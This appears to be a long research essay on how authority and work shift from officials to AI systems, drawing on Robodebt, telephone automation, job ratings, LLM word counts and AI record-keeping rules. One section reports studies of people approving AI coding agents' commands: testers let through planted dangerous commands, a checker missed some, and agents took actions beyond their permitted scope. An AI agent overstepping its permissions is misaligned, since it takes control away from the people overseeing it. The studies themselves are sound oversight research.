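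The legal advice is the most important of these documents because it shows that one department had a warning before the scheme began. The Commission found no evidence that anyone passed the advice to Human Services at the time, but somebody may have mentioned it in an unrecorded conversation. The Goulburn Post quotes the Commission's criticism of "woefully inadequate record keeping practices", so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that nobody passed the advice on.

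Part of the dispute was about the baseline. Scott Morrison, the minister who put the scheme forward and later became prime minister, testified that he had been told averaging was established practice. If it was, the computer would only have been doing faster what officials already did. The Commission rejected his evidence as untrue, according to the Goulburn Post. That finding is about what Morrison was told, so it does not settle how often officials averaged incomes before 2015. Settling that would require a sample of old case files showing how each debt was calculated.

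Robodebt fits part of what Bovens and Zouridis describe. One rule governed hundreds of thousands of cases, and the Commission called the system "extremely rigid" because it would not change until people rewrote the rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. But officials and ministers, rather than programmers, made the main decisions. Officials set out the scheme in a written minute before it was built, and ministers chose to go ahead.

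In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The Dutch grants office had a human in the loop in the early 1980s, but that person only pressed a button. In Australia, a reviewer would have prevented false debts only if they had enough time to obtain payslips and the authority to cancel a debt.

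### Which papers settled the question?

The Commonwealth gave the Royal Commission more than 958,000 documents in response to 180 formal demands, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Commission also heard 115 witnesses. Historians usually cannot demand documents or summon witnesses, and they start work after offices have discarded most of their files. If the November 2014 advice had disappeared, the June minute would have made it look as if nobody in government had noticed a legal problem.

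In both Britain and Australia, the decisive papers were dated letters, minutes and advice in which officials explained their reasons to one another. Staff counts were essential for showing that something had changed, but they usually fitted more than one explanation. The payroll specification is useful in a different way, because later readers can compare its rules with the law.

Offices usually destroyed routine case files, worksheets and superseded desk instructions, which are the papers most likely to show a junior clerk's judgement. Even these often record only the result. A clerk who telephoned a student's college, or decided that a late form was good enough, may have written down only the amount to pay.

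## How have old records been used to measure work passing to machines?

Histories of government computing can often show that an office changed, but seldom by how much. The size of the change is easier to calculate when, as with American telephone exchanges, one record gives the date a machine took over and another counts the workers before and after.

### Telephone operators

In 1920 an operator connected each local call by plugging wires into a switchboard. About 2 per cent of all working women in the United States were telephone operators, as were about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, hired mainly from the latter group and employed no Black operators until after 1940. Around 1920 its local companies began installing equipment that let callers dial numbers themselves. Each change to dialling, called a cutover, took two or three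 years to prepare and only minutes to carry out.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) measures what happened to the women who worked as telephone operators when US cities switched to dial service. AT&T had no central list of the switchover dates because its local companies made the decisions separately. The researchers found one document from 1937 in the company's archive with dates for 164 of the larger cities. For the rest, they went through more than 26,000 pages of digitised local newspapers, where the dates had been published for readers. The two sources nearly always agreed on cities that both covered. Together they gave dates for 688 cities that changed over before the 1940 census.

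Without these dates, the national figures would have been misleading. The census counted about 135,000 operators in the telephone industry in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, although nearly a third of AT&T's telephones had dials by then. The network was growing, and new hiring elsewhere hid the jobs lost. The date of the invention wouldn't have helped either. In an earlier paper, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), Feigenbaum and Gross date mechanical switching to the 1880s, but AT&T began adopting it only in the late 1910s and didn't finish until 1978.

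The dates made it possible to compare similar places. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Suppose that between two censuses the number of young operators falls from 100 to 40 in a city that introduces dialling, and rises from 100 to 110 in a similar city that doesn't. The estimated effect is:

(40 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −70

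The first city lost 60 operators but would probably have gained 10 without the machines. Feigenbaum and Gross applied this method, called difference-in-differences, to 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched to dialling before 1940. They adjusted for the fact that larger cities tended to switch first. The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent as soon as dialling began.

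A city whose newspapers are missing could look like one that kept its switchboards, which would make the effect seem smaller. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation for cities with continuous newspaper coverage and found similar or slightly larger losses.

Following individual women was harder, because most changed their surname when they married. The researchers used FamilySearch, a public website where people attach census entries to their relatives in a shared family tree. This let them find 16,253 of the 96,183 operators from 1920 (about 17 per cent) in the 1930 census. Women whose descendants research family history are not a random sample, so the researchers weighted the results to correct for measurable differences. They then compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood.

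Operators whose city had changed over were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to still be operators ten years later. Those over 25 lost most, and were about 7 points less likely to have any job at all. Among the women who still worked, the cutover made a move to a lower-paying occupation about 10 points more likely. Pay is measured by what women in each occupation typically earned in 1940, because earlier censuses didn't ask about wages.

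Women who reached working age after a cutover did better. Among working women aged 16 to 25, the share employed as operators fell by 1.51 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.81 points and the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.52 points. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that automation did not reduce employment in these later groups.

That conclusion is less certain than the loss of operators' jobs. Young women's employment rate changed by an estimated +0.03 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range of about −0.81 to +0.87. The lost operator jobs had employed 0.66 per cent of young women in the group, so the range includes the possibility that nothing replaced them. The growth in restaurant and secretarial work makes this unlikely, but employment did fall after cutovers in the cities that suffered most at the start of the Great Depression.

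### A dictionary of jobs

A census return gives a person's occupation but not what the work involved. To find that out, economists have used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (DOT), which the US Department of Labor first published in 1939 to help public employment offices match people with vacancies. The department's examiners visited workplaces and eventually rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 features, including training time, physical demands and the temperament a worker needed.

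In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) used the ratings to test whether computers had replaced people in routine tasks, meaning those a machine can do by following explicit rules. They ranked jobs on each rating so that the average worker in 1960 scored 50. Then they kept the ratings from the 1977 edition fixed and used census and survey data to track how employment moved between occupations.

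Suppose half of all workers are clerks, who score 25 for planning, and half are managers, who score 75. The average is 50. If managers become 60 per cent of the workforce, it rises to 55:

(0.4 × 25) + (0.6 × 75) = 55

The average rises by 5 points even though nobody's job has changed.

| Kind of task | DOT rating that stands in for it | Change in average score, 1970–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine, dealing with people | Direction, control and planning | +11.5 |
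| Non-routine, analytical | Mathematical reasoning | +6.8 |
| Routine, mental | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | −8.7 |
| Routine, manual | Finger dexterity | −4.3 |

Both kinds of routine work had been growing in the 1960s, so the timing fits the spread of computers. Industries with more routine work in 1960 also used computers more in 1997. An industry whose routine share was 10 percentage points higher ranked about 19 points higher for computer use, on a scale of 100. But routine work explained only a tenth of the variation in computer use between industries.

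Fixed task ratings miss changes within an occupation, so Autor and colleagues compared the 1977 edition of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles with the 1991 revision. Almost half of the estimated effect of task changes on demand for college-educated workers came from changes within occupations that kept the same name, which records of job titles and headcounts alone would not show.

The rating for direction, control and planning comes closest to a measure of decision-making, and it rose more than any other. In the same decades, officials at the Dutch student grants office lost most of their discretion. These findings are about different countries, but both could be true of one country. If firms hire more managers while a computer takes over decisions from caseworkers, the national average can rise even as the caseworkers make fewer decisions.

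The ratings had faults. A committee of the National Research Council reviewed the dictionary at the government's request. In the preface to its report, *Work, Jobs, and Occupations* (Miller, Treiman and colleagues, 1980), the committee warned that the content of an occupation "may change dramatically although its title remains unaltered". Autor and colleagues cite the review's findings that examiners had sampled too few occupations, particularly in services, that some ratings were vaguely defined, and that important skills were missing.

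The ratings were hard to check because most of the data existed nowhere else. According to a chapter of the review on the National Academies' website, many researchers instead treated the dictionary as the standard for judging other data. For an appendix, *The Rating of Worker Functions and Worker Traits*, Cain and Green studied how far different raters agreed about the same job descriptions. This kind of test can reveal careless scoring, but not a prejudice that the raters share. The committee also examined whether the ratings were biased by sex, a serious concern at a time when many more women were entering paid work.

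Autor and colleagues expected these faults to make their results less precise. That is reasonable if the errors were random, but a consistent error could create or hide a trend. If examiners in 1991 kept an old rating because nobody had revisited the workplace, the job would appear unchanged.

The series broke in December 1998, when the Department of Labor released the first database of O\*NET, the dictionary's successor, which reduced the 12,000 occupations to about 1,100. Autor and colleagues judged O\*NET unsuitable for measuring change over time. To connect it to the older ratings, researchers would need to code a set of jobs under both systems, as US statisticians did with death certificates. According to a later National Academy of Sciences review, *A Database for a Changing Economy*, the Social Security Administration still relied on the old dictionary for disability decisions.

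### Excess words in scientific papers

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that generate text, use some words, such as "delves", more often than human authors do. A sudden rise in such words across many thousands of abstracts is evidence that authors are using AI, although a single use proves nothing. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues measured such rises in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024). Their method resembles the calculation of excess deaths in an epidemic, which is the number of deaths that occurred minus the number expected based on earlier years.

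Kobak's team identified 379 words that had become unusually common in abstracts by 2024. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, applied an improved method to 1.19 million open-access papers. One of the words was "these", and the calculation for abstracts from December 2025 has three steps:

1. Draw a straight line through the share of abstracts that contained "these" in each month from 2018 to 2022, and extend it. The line predicts 33 per cent for December 2025.
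2. Subtract this from the actual share, which was 50 per cent. If human writing followed the old trend, at least 17 per cent of abstracts had help from an LLM.
3. Allow for AI-assisted abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway and so add nothing to the excess. Only the other 67 in every 100 could show a change, and 17 did. The minimum becomes 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or about 25 per cent.

The third step assumes that authors who use AI would otherwise have written like everyone else. The researchers' results cast doubt on this. Before 2023, papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers contained the marker words much less often, and those countries now show more AI use, at 72 per cent of papers in 2025 against 37 per cent for English-speaking countries. If AI users would have put "these" in only 20 per cent of their abstracts, the minimum would be 0.17 ÷ 0.80, or 21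 per cent. The simpler figure of 17 per cent doesn't depend on this assumption.

Counting the papers that contain a single word gives a low figure because LLMs don't use that word every time. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers that contained at least one word from a larger set. They chose the set that gave the highest minimum without too much statistical error. Nearly every paper contained a word from such a set, so they treated the result as an estimate of the true share.

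| Estimated share with signs of LLM help | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

Earlier studies that only subtracted the expected share from the actual one had put the figure for 2024 at 12 to 16 per cent. The new estimates are more plausible, partly because they fit a publisher's survey from mid-2025, in which more than 70 per cent of researchers said they used LLMs for help with writing. A paper can count towards the 89 per cent if an LLM edited a single paragraph, so the figure doesn't mean that AI wrote nine tenths of the text. In passages of 255 words, the December estimate was 68 per cent for discussion sections and 32 per cent for descriptions of methods.

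The baseline becomes less reliable every year. Nobody can observe how scientists would have written in 2025 if LLMs did not exist, and by 2030 the line would extend eight years beyond its last data point. People may pick up words from the AI text they read, which would make the estimates too high. If human authors had come to use "these" in 38 per cent of abstracts instead of 33, the minimum from that word would drop from 25 to 19 per cent. Other authors now avoid words that have become notorious, which lowers the estimates. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger, though they expect both to be small compared with direct editing by LLMs. New models may also favour different words, so a list based on 2024 abstracts could miss some of the text they edit.

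Older text is valuable because nobody can collect it again. Robyn Speer's *wordfreq* is a free database of word frequencies in more than 40 languages, built from sources such as Wikipedia, film subtitles, books, web pages and social media. Its data stop at about 2021. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated* (2024), Speer explained that AI-generated text had contaminated the web, and wrote, "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans." Speer also stopped because Twitter and Reddit had closed off data that used to be free, and because she did not want to do work that might benefit generative AI.

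Speer's judgement is fair for text gathered in bulk from the web, but too pessimistic for texts whose origin is known, such as transcripts of recorded conversations. Even the clean part of wordfreq couldn't support the calculation for the word "these", because it gives only one frequency for each word, and Holzwarth and colleagues needed dated documents to work out a trend.

### Who had the authority?

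These records measure labour much better than authority, the power to decide or to refuse.

| Record | Shift it made measurable | What it leaves out about authority |
|---|---|---|
| Cutover dates and census returns | Operators' jobs lost, and what the women did next | What operators had been free to decide |
| Job ratings | Movement of workers towards jobs with more planning and direction | Who could overrule the person in the job |
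| Dated scientific papers | Share of papers written with AI help | Whether the author or the AI chose the argument |

The telephone records show who had the authority to automate. AT&T's engineers began recommending dialling for large cities in 1917, but the managers of the local companies decided whether and when to install it, and they might first need a regulator's approval. The census has no comparable information about the operators' own choices. The operators who remained after a switch to dialling handled long-distance, information and emergency calls, which took more experience. The average operator may therefore have had more discretion after automation, even though far fewer women had the job.

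An excess of certain words is just as ambiguous. Suppose researchers applied the method to the imaginary benefits office's refusal letters and found that an LLM had helped to write 90 per cent of them. The wording could be the same whether the officials decided each refusal themselves and used the LLM only to put the reasons politely, or sent its letters unread.

Authority to make decisions can also pass to a machine without any work passing to it. If the benefits office changed its rules so that the system's refusals took effect unless an official objected within a day, it could keep the same staff, job titles and letters. Researchers could find the change only by comparing the old and new versions of the rule, not from a headcount, a job rating or a word count.

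## What must organisations record today about AI in decisions?

Current record-keeping duties will partly determine whether an office's old rules, and some record of what its officials did with each AI draft, still exist in 2040. For US agencies, the main law is the Federal Records Act, which requires them to document their decisions and procedures and to destroy records only under an approved schedule.

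### The memorandum of August 2026

The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains what the Act means for officials who use tools such as ChatGPT. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* dates the memorandum to 21 August. Under the guidance, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Information becomes a record only if an agency made or received it in the course of public business, and has kept it or ought to keep it for its value as evidence or information.

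A prompt or an AI answer is more likely to be a record if officials relied on it in a decision, passed it to colleagues or saved it in an agency system. Search results that nobody used are probably not records, and an agency can delete non-records without a records schedule.

The same test applies to audit trails, the logs of what users typed and what the system returned. Keeping such a log does not by itself create a record. In one of the memorandum's examples, a security department suspects an employee of misusing an AI platform, extracts that person's log and uses it in an investigation. The extract then becomes a record. The test therefore protects evidence of suspected misconduct but not logs of routine use.

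Staff can also destroy some AI records quickly. They may destroy a transitory record, which the agency needs for less than 180 days and not for legal or financial obligations, when they no longer need it. They may destroy an intermediary record, which somebody used to create a later record, once the later one exists. The memorandum calls the use of AI "secondary", so most other AI output follows the schedule for the final product. For example, an e-mail written with AI is kept as long as any other e-mail of its type.

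### One refusal, traced through the rules

Suppose the imaginary benefits office is a US agency that uses a commercial AI model. An official asks the model to summarise an application and draft a decision, reads the draft refusal, changes one sentence and approves it. The table shows how the memorandum applies to the material this process creates.

| Material | Likely status | When the agency may delete it |
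|---|---|---|
| Application and final letter, with the official's approval | Record | When its schedule for case files allows |
| AI summary and draft refusal, saved in the case system | Record, probably intermediary | Once the final letter exists |
| Prompt, saved in the case system | Record, probably transitory or intermediary | Within months, or once the letter exists |
| An earlier AI draft that the official ignored | Probably not a record | At any time |
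| Audit trail that nobody has extracted and used | Probably not a record | At any time |
| The commercial AI model | Not a record | The agency has no duty to keep it |
| The office's policy on using AI | Record | Only under a schedule specific to the agency |

The case file will contain an application, a letter and a named official's approval, but a later reader may be unable to tell whether the official or the AI system drafted the letter. This is an inference from the rules, and an agency may keep more records than they require.

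The override rate would disappear too, because calculating it requires both the draft and the final decision. If officials changed 60 of 600 drafts a week in 2026 and 6 of 600 in 2030, the rate would have fallen from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but each week would still leave 600 approved letters.

An agency has good grounds for keeping the drafts. The 2017 version of the National Archives' general schedule for intermediary records excludes anything an agency needs as evidence of decision-making. The memorandum's short definition omits that condition, but a recommendation that an official adopted is arguably evidence of this kind. The National Archives also gives the example of an agency that requires staff to save the prompts they use to search for documents under the Freedom of Information Act, in case they have to explain the search later. A benefits office could adopt the same rule for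 refusals.

### Why archives let most drafts go

Keeping everything would mean keeping a lot of trivia. An official put the number of users under the government's AI deals at more than 3.4 million in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. If each user sent five prompts a day, 250 working days a year would produce 4.25 billion prompts, many of them about meeting times or wording.

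Archivists judge a record by its content and purpose, whatever tool produced it, and they have long let officials throw away rough notes and minor drafts. By the same reasoning, the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* lets staff delete the AI transcript of a routine meeting once they have accepted and filed the formal minutes.

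The comparison with human drafts works for content but is weaker for authorship. When an official threw away a handwritten draft in 1990, later readers could safely assume that a person had written the letter. But deleting an AI draft can remove the only sign that a machine wrote the letter.

### What Australian archives want kept

The National Archives of Australia, by contrast, treats AI content that an agency creates or receives as a Commonwealth record, but allows staff to destroy low-value material as a normal administrative practice. Agencies must keep AI output that officials relied on to support a decision, or that is the best evidence of what the agency did. They may also need to keep the prompts and source material. If an agency can't capture prompts it has identified as necessary evidence, the Archives advises it to consider whether to use AI for the task.

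The advice is stricter for systems that make decisions with little supervision. The agency should document how the system works in general and, as far as possible, how it reached each decision. Under this guidance, the benefits office would probably keep the draft refusal, along with whatever was needed to explain it.

The archive also wants a label on AI content that staff accept as final without human review. The rule doesn't define how much checking counts as review, so an official who looked at a draft for twelve seconds before approving it might consider it reviewed and leave the label off.

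State archives go further in some respects. Public Record Office Victoria recommends that public offices document the final decision, the code, the computing environment and the "intermediate logic" behind the result. They should also record which actions an AI system may take and when a person must confirm or carry out an action. That would preserve much of what a later observer needs to know about who or what had authority to act, provided offices keep the old version whenever they change these rules.

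The State Records Office of Western Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Record Keeping* (2026) adds a user notice on AI-made documents and a register of AI uses. It also cites a privacy rule that requires the public bodies it covers to create or capture key records when they use personal information in automated decisions that are significant to individuals.

Much of the Australian guidance lets agencies judge risk for themselves, so an office that considers its refusals routine may still keep few records. But the guidance is better suited to recovering a baseline than the US memorandum, because it makes reliance on AI in a decision a reason to keep the supporting material.

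### Six months of logs in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers private companies as well as public bodies. Its main record-keeping duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those employers use to screen job applicants and those public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits. Some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task are exempt, unless they profile people.

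A high-risk system must record events automatically while it runs. Its supplier and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, sets a different rule. The supplier must also keep the technical documentation, including an assessment of the human oversight the system needs, for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service.

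The Act also requires suppliers to design the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits and disregard or reverse its output. The organisation using the system must assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The two retention periods would give later researchers a lopsided record. If a system went into service in January 2028, its documentation would still describe in 2035 how people were supposed to supervise it, but the logs from its first month could have been deleted by August 2028.

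Even a complete log may not identify the human reviewer. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act requires the log to identify the people who verified the results. It sets no equivalent minimum for benefits or recruitment systems, whose logs must help with monitoring the system and spotting risks. A supplier could also log who the reviewer was and what they changed, but the Act does not list these details.

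These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment. The new date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment belongs to the same package as the proposed GDPR changes.

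AI systems already on the market may have longer to comply. The Act's 2024 text covered most of them only if their design later changed significantly, although it set a final deadline of August 2030 for those intended for public authorities. An office can therefore hand work to AI in 2026 or 2027 before the Act's logging duty applies to it. Even once the duty applies, the log will contain no records from before the AI was introduced, just as many wildlife surveys began only after the animals had declined. These duties do not require the office to describe how its staff previously decided cases.

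### Counting systems in public registers

Public registers name the AI systems in use and are easier to consult than office files. US agencies list their systems in annual inventories, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines. The combined inventory for 2025 has 3,611 entries. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the increase as 105 per cent, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives it as 69 per cent.

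The two calculations use different baselines for 2024. Government Executive started from 1,757 entries, but OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* had 2,133 by 23 January 2025. OMB updated the inventory on a rolling basis, so the lower number is probably an earlier count.

Neither percentage shows how much AI use grew. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, and the agency told FedScoop, for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that it had begun reporting research uses it previously left out. Without NASA, the rise from the later baseline is about 51 per cent:

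(3,611 − 425) ÷ (2,133 − 18) = 1.51

OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required agencies to state in their inventories whether a system could act "without direct human involvement" in ways that significantly affected rights or safety. This question was close to one about AI delegation, but agencies answered it only for systems already classed as affecting rights or safety. The list of fields in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) omits the question, although agencies must still report on operator training, fail-safes and appeals for deployed high-impact systems.

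The definition of a risky system changed as well. In 2024 it covered systems that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome, but in 2025 it covered only those whose output was "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years by agency and name. Of those flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. More than half of those 32 lost it because the agency did not consider the AI the principal basis for a decision.

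Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to establish whether a system was part of the decision-making process. Under a "principal basis" test, the benefits office's managers could argue that every refusal rested mainly on the official's approval, even if officials approved every draft unread.

Ordinary drafting is even harder to trace. Agencies may report using AI for first drafts once for the whole organisation, unless the use is high-impact. So an agency where ten people draft with AI can have the same entry as one where 10,000 do.

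Old versions of the inventories survive unevenly. In 2024 agencies had to keep retired systems on the list, marked as no longer in use. Under the 2025 rules they may drop a system after reporting it as retired once. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* still offers the 2024 list beside the new one. The EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* shows that the agency first released its 2025 spreadsheet in February 2026 and replaced it with a version dated May. The Data Rescue Project, whose volunteers copied other federal data in 2025, saved OMB's combined 2024 inventory on 21 February 2025, according to its page *Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025).

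Britain's register has fewer entries but more detail about each system. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Its template has fields for how a tool fits into the decision process and for human decisions and review. Most teams need only three to five hours to write a record once they have the information.

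The register had 59 records in May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Much of the growth came from a government commitment to publish records for all eligible tools that departments had identified by March 2025, so this rise is also a poor measure of how fast AI use grew.

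The website *Algorithmic transparency records* gives each record's publication date and template version, and discontinued tools can stay listed under a "Retired" category. Its search filters don't include human involvement, so a researcher would have to read the records one by one for that information. If a record is amended, the date and template version can't show what it contained before the change.

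The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, and its template also has a field for human intervention. In both countries, organisations use this field to describe how they intend people to supervise a tool, but it can't show how often officials overruled the tool.

### Paradata

Archivists use the word paradata for a record of how a result was produced, including which steps people took and which machines took. The word comes from survey research in the late 1990s, where it described by-products of computer-assisted interviews, such as the time each question took. Metadata for the benefits office's letter would include its date, author and file number. Its paradata could show which version of the model recommended refusal and wrote the draft, and that an official opened that draft for twelve seconds and changed nothing.

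InterPARES, an international research programme on trustworthy digital records led from the University of British Columbia, has studied paradata for AI since 2021. Much of this work concerns how archives themselves use AI, for example to describe or sort their collections. Its researchers distinguish technical paradata, such as model versions, training data and logs, from organisational paradata, such as policies, impact assessments and staff training. The benefits office would need both, because a log can show that an official approved a draft, but only the office's rules show whether the official was allowed to reject it.

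Records manager James Miller describes the same problem with e-mail in *Beyond Capture*. An organisation can preserve its messages and still lose the connections and reasons that explain how it reached a decision. Miller, who spent years putting schemes like Capstone into practice, proposes to build on them by linking saved messages to the decisions they influenced.

Paradata also have limits. A language model can list reasons for a refusal, but those reasons may not describe the computation that led to it. The version number is useful only if someone can still find out how that version behaved, and the supplier may have withdrawn it. The agency would therefore have to keep test results from the time, or a set of cases with the model's answers.

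## Which records of human decision-making should be kept now?

Under current rules, a signature may be the only evidence of human judgement that an office keeps for long. A signature is a proxy for that judgement and can stop reflecting it, just as the northern tree rings stopped tracking temperature.

### Ten thousand signatures

A larger version of the imaginary benefits office decides 10,000 applications a month. In both 2026 and 2030, an AI system drafts every decision and an official reviews and signs it.

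| | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions signed by a person | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Median review time | 18 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Override rate | 9% | 0.2% |
| Drafts changed each month | 900 | 20 |

If the average review took as long as the median one, officials spent 3,000 hours a month on review in 2026 and about 56 in 2030. At 150 working hours a month per official, that is a drop from 20 full-time officials to less than half of one. The number of signatures did not change, so counting signatures alone would miss this drop.

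The officials may have stopped checking, or the AI may have improved so much that they had little left to correct. The override rate can't separate these explanations because it depends on both the drafts and the reviewers. Leaving aside good drafts that officials change by mistake:

override rate = share of drafts that are wrong × share of wrong drafts that officials correct

These invented figures all fit the logs:

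| | Drafts that are wrong | Wrong drafts that officials correct | Override rate | Wrong decisions sent out each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 90% | 9% | 100 |
| 2030, if the AI improved | 0.22% | 90% | 0.2% | 2 |
| 2030, if officials stopped checking | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | 980 |

More ordinary explanations are also possible. A new law may have made claims simpler, or the office may have moved the hard ones to another team. Officials may be asking the AI to redo a draft until they agree with it, while the log records only the last version. A software update may have changed when timing begins.

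Old procedures and counts of each type of case would show whether the claims had become simpler. Saving every draft, not just the last, would show the repeated requests. Successful appeals would eventually rise if officials were approving bad refusals, but appeals take months, and people who wrongly receive money rarely complain. To find out whether the AI improved, someone has to decide a sample of cases without it.

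Nobody can weigh the evidence on a benefit claim in 20 seconds, so unless the log is faulty, authority has moved to the AI under either of the main explanations. Whether the AI improved is relevant to a separate question, whether applicants are better off.

### How often do people catch a bad request?

The best published figures on routine approval come from programmers who use AI agents, many of which ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless.

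To test how well people were checking, a research firm paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

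Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the checker, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also risked less than people working on their own projects. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests lead people to click "OK" without thinking, but points out that the checker still missed 11 per cent of the commands.

People did better in another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who had to approve an agent's actions as it worked let through 40 per cent (96 of 238) of those that went beyond what it was supposed to do. Because this differs so much from Anthropic's 86 per cent, a benefits office would have to run its own test rather than borrow either figure.

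Some approvals also reflect how the tool asks for them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make the command's effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what users want.

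### Nine records and what each one answers

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI companies have automated their own research. Several have close counterparts in a benefits office.

| Record to keep | Question it answers | Related measure in Chan and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Dated delegations of authority | Who or what could decide, and who could overrule the decision? | List of what AI systems may do and the approval each action needs |
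| Staffing by role | How many hours of review were possible? | Number and seniority of researchers |
| Every version of the procedures | What did an official have to check before signing? | None |
| Sign-off log | Who approved which case, and when? | Survey questions added to existing sign-offs |
| Review time for each case | Could the official have read the evidence? | Software that tracks how researchers spend their time |
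| Override rate by type of case | How often did people change the AI's answer? | Survey question on AI advice adopted almost unchanged |
| Appeals and reversals | How often did somebody outside the office find a decision wrong? | Defects in AI output, sorted by level of review |
| The AI's draft beside the final decision | Did the official change the outcome or only the wording? | None |
| Notes on changes to the logging system | Is a jump in the figures real? | None |

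Chan and colleagues wrote about AI companies, not benefits offices, so applying their measures to a benefits office is an extrapolation. This section also includes records that their proposal does not, based on what went wrong elsewhere. Weather services, for example, would need less statistical analysis to detect thermometer moves if station staff had always recorded them.

These records are most useful together because any one of them can be misleading alone. Chan and colleagues warn that a list of permissions may not match practice, since "human approval could be perfunctory". Review times would help to show whether it is. They also expect that staff numbers could stay high or rise until AI can do the whole job, because people become more valuable for the parts it can't do. A stable headcount is therefore weak evidence that people are still making the decisions.

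Staffing records can reveal errors in logged review time. If the log shows 56 hours of review a month but the office still employs 20 full-time reviewers who do nothing else, the log is probably missing most of their work.

The office also has to define "human review" and "override". Chan and colleagues note that one company may count a quick glance as human review while another counts only a detailed audit. For overrides, a sensible rule would record separately whether the official changed the outcome, the amount, the reasons or only the wording, so that correcting punctuation isn't counted the same as granting a claim that the AI refused.

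### A sample decided without AI

All nine records are by-products of ordinary work, and none shows what officials would have decided on their own. The office could find out by setting aside a random sample of cases each year:

1. A program picks about 66 applications a month, so that nobody can choose the easy ones.
2. An official decides each case without AI and writes down the reasons.
3. The AI drafts a decision on the same application, which the official can't see.
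4. A second official independently decides some of the cases, to show how often people disagree with each other.
5. A senior official settles any differences before the letter goes out, and the office keeps all the versions.

Chan and colleagues propose a related comparison of people, AI systems and mixed teams on research tasks. The plan for a benefits office adapts that comparison, and other offices might need a different plan.

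The number of cases depends on how precise the answer has to be. Suppose people and the AI disagree on about 9 per cent of applications, and the office wants to know the rate to within two percentage points. For a simple random sample and the usual 95 per cent confidence level, it needs:

1.96² × 0.09 × (1 − 0.09) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 787 cases

That is about 790 a year, out of 120,000. At 18 minutes each, deciding them would take 237 hours, plus time to write down reasons and get second opinions.

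If the sample in 2030 still shows 9 per cent disagreement while officials override only 0.2 per cent of ordinary drafts, they are signing decisions they would not have made themselves. If disagreement has fallen close to zero, the AI may have improved, or officials may have adopted its habits after reading its drafts for four years, which would be a form of shifting baseline.

To help settle this, the office could run its 2030 system on the cases from 2026, under the rules that applied then, and compare the results with what people decided. If the system matched those decisions more closely than the old one did, that would suggest the AI had moved towards people's earlier judgement, provided nobody had trained it on those cases. Agreement wouldn't prove a decision correct, because people and AI can make the same mistake, but an independent panel could use the written reasons to check.

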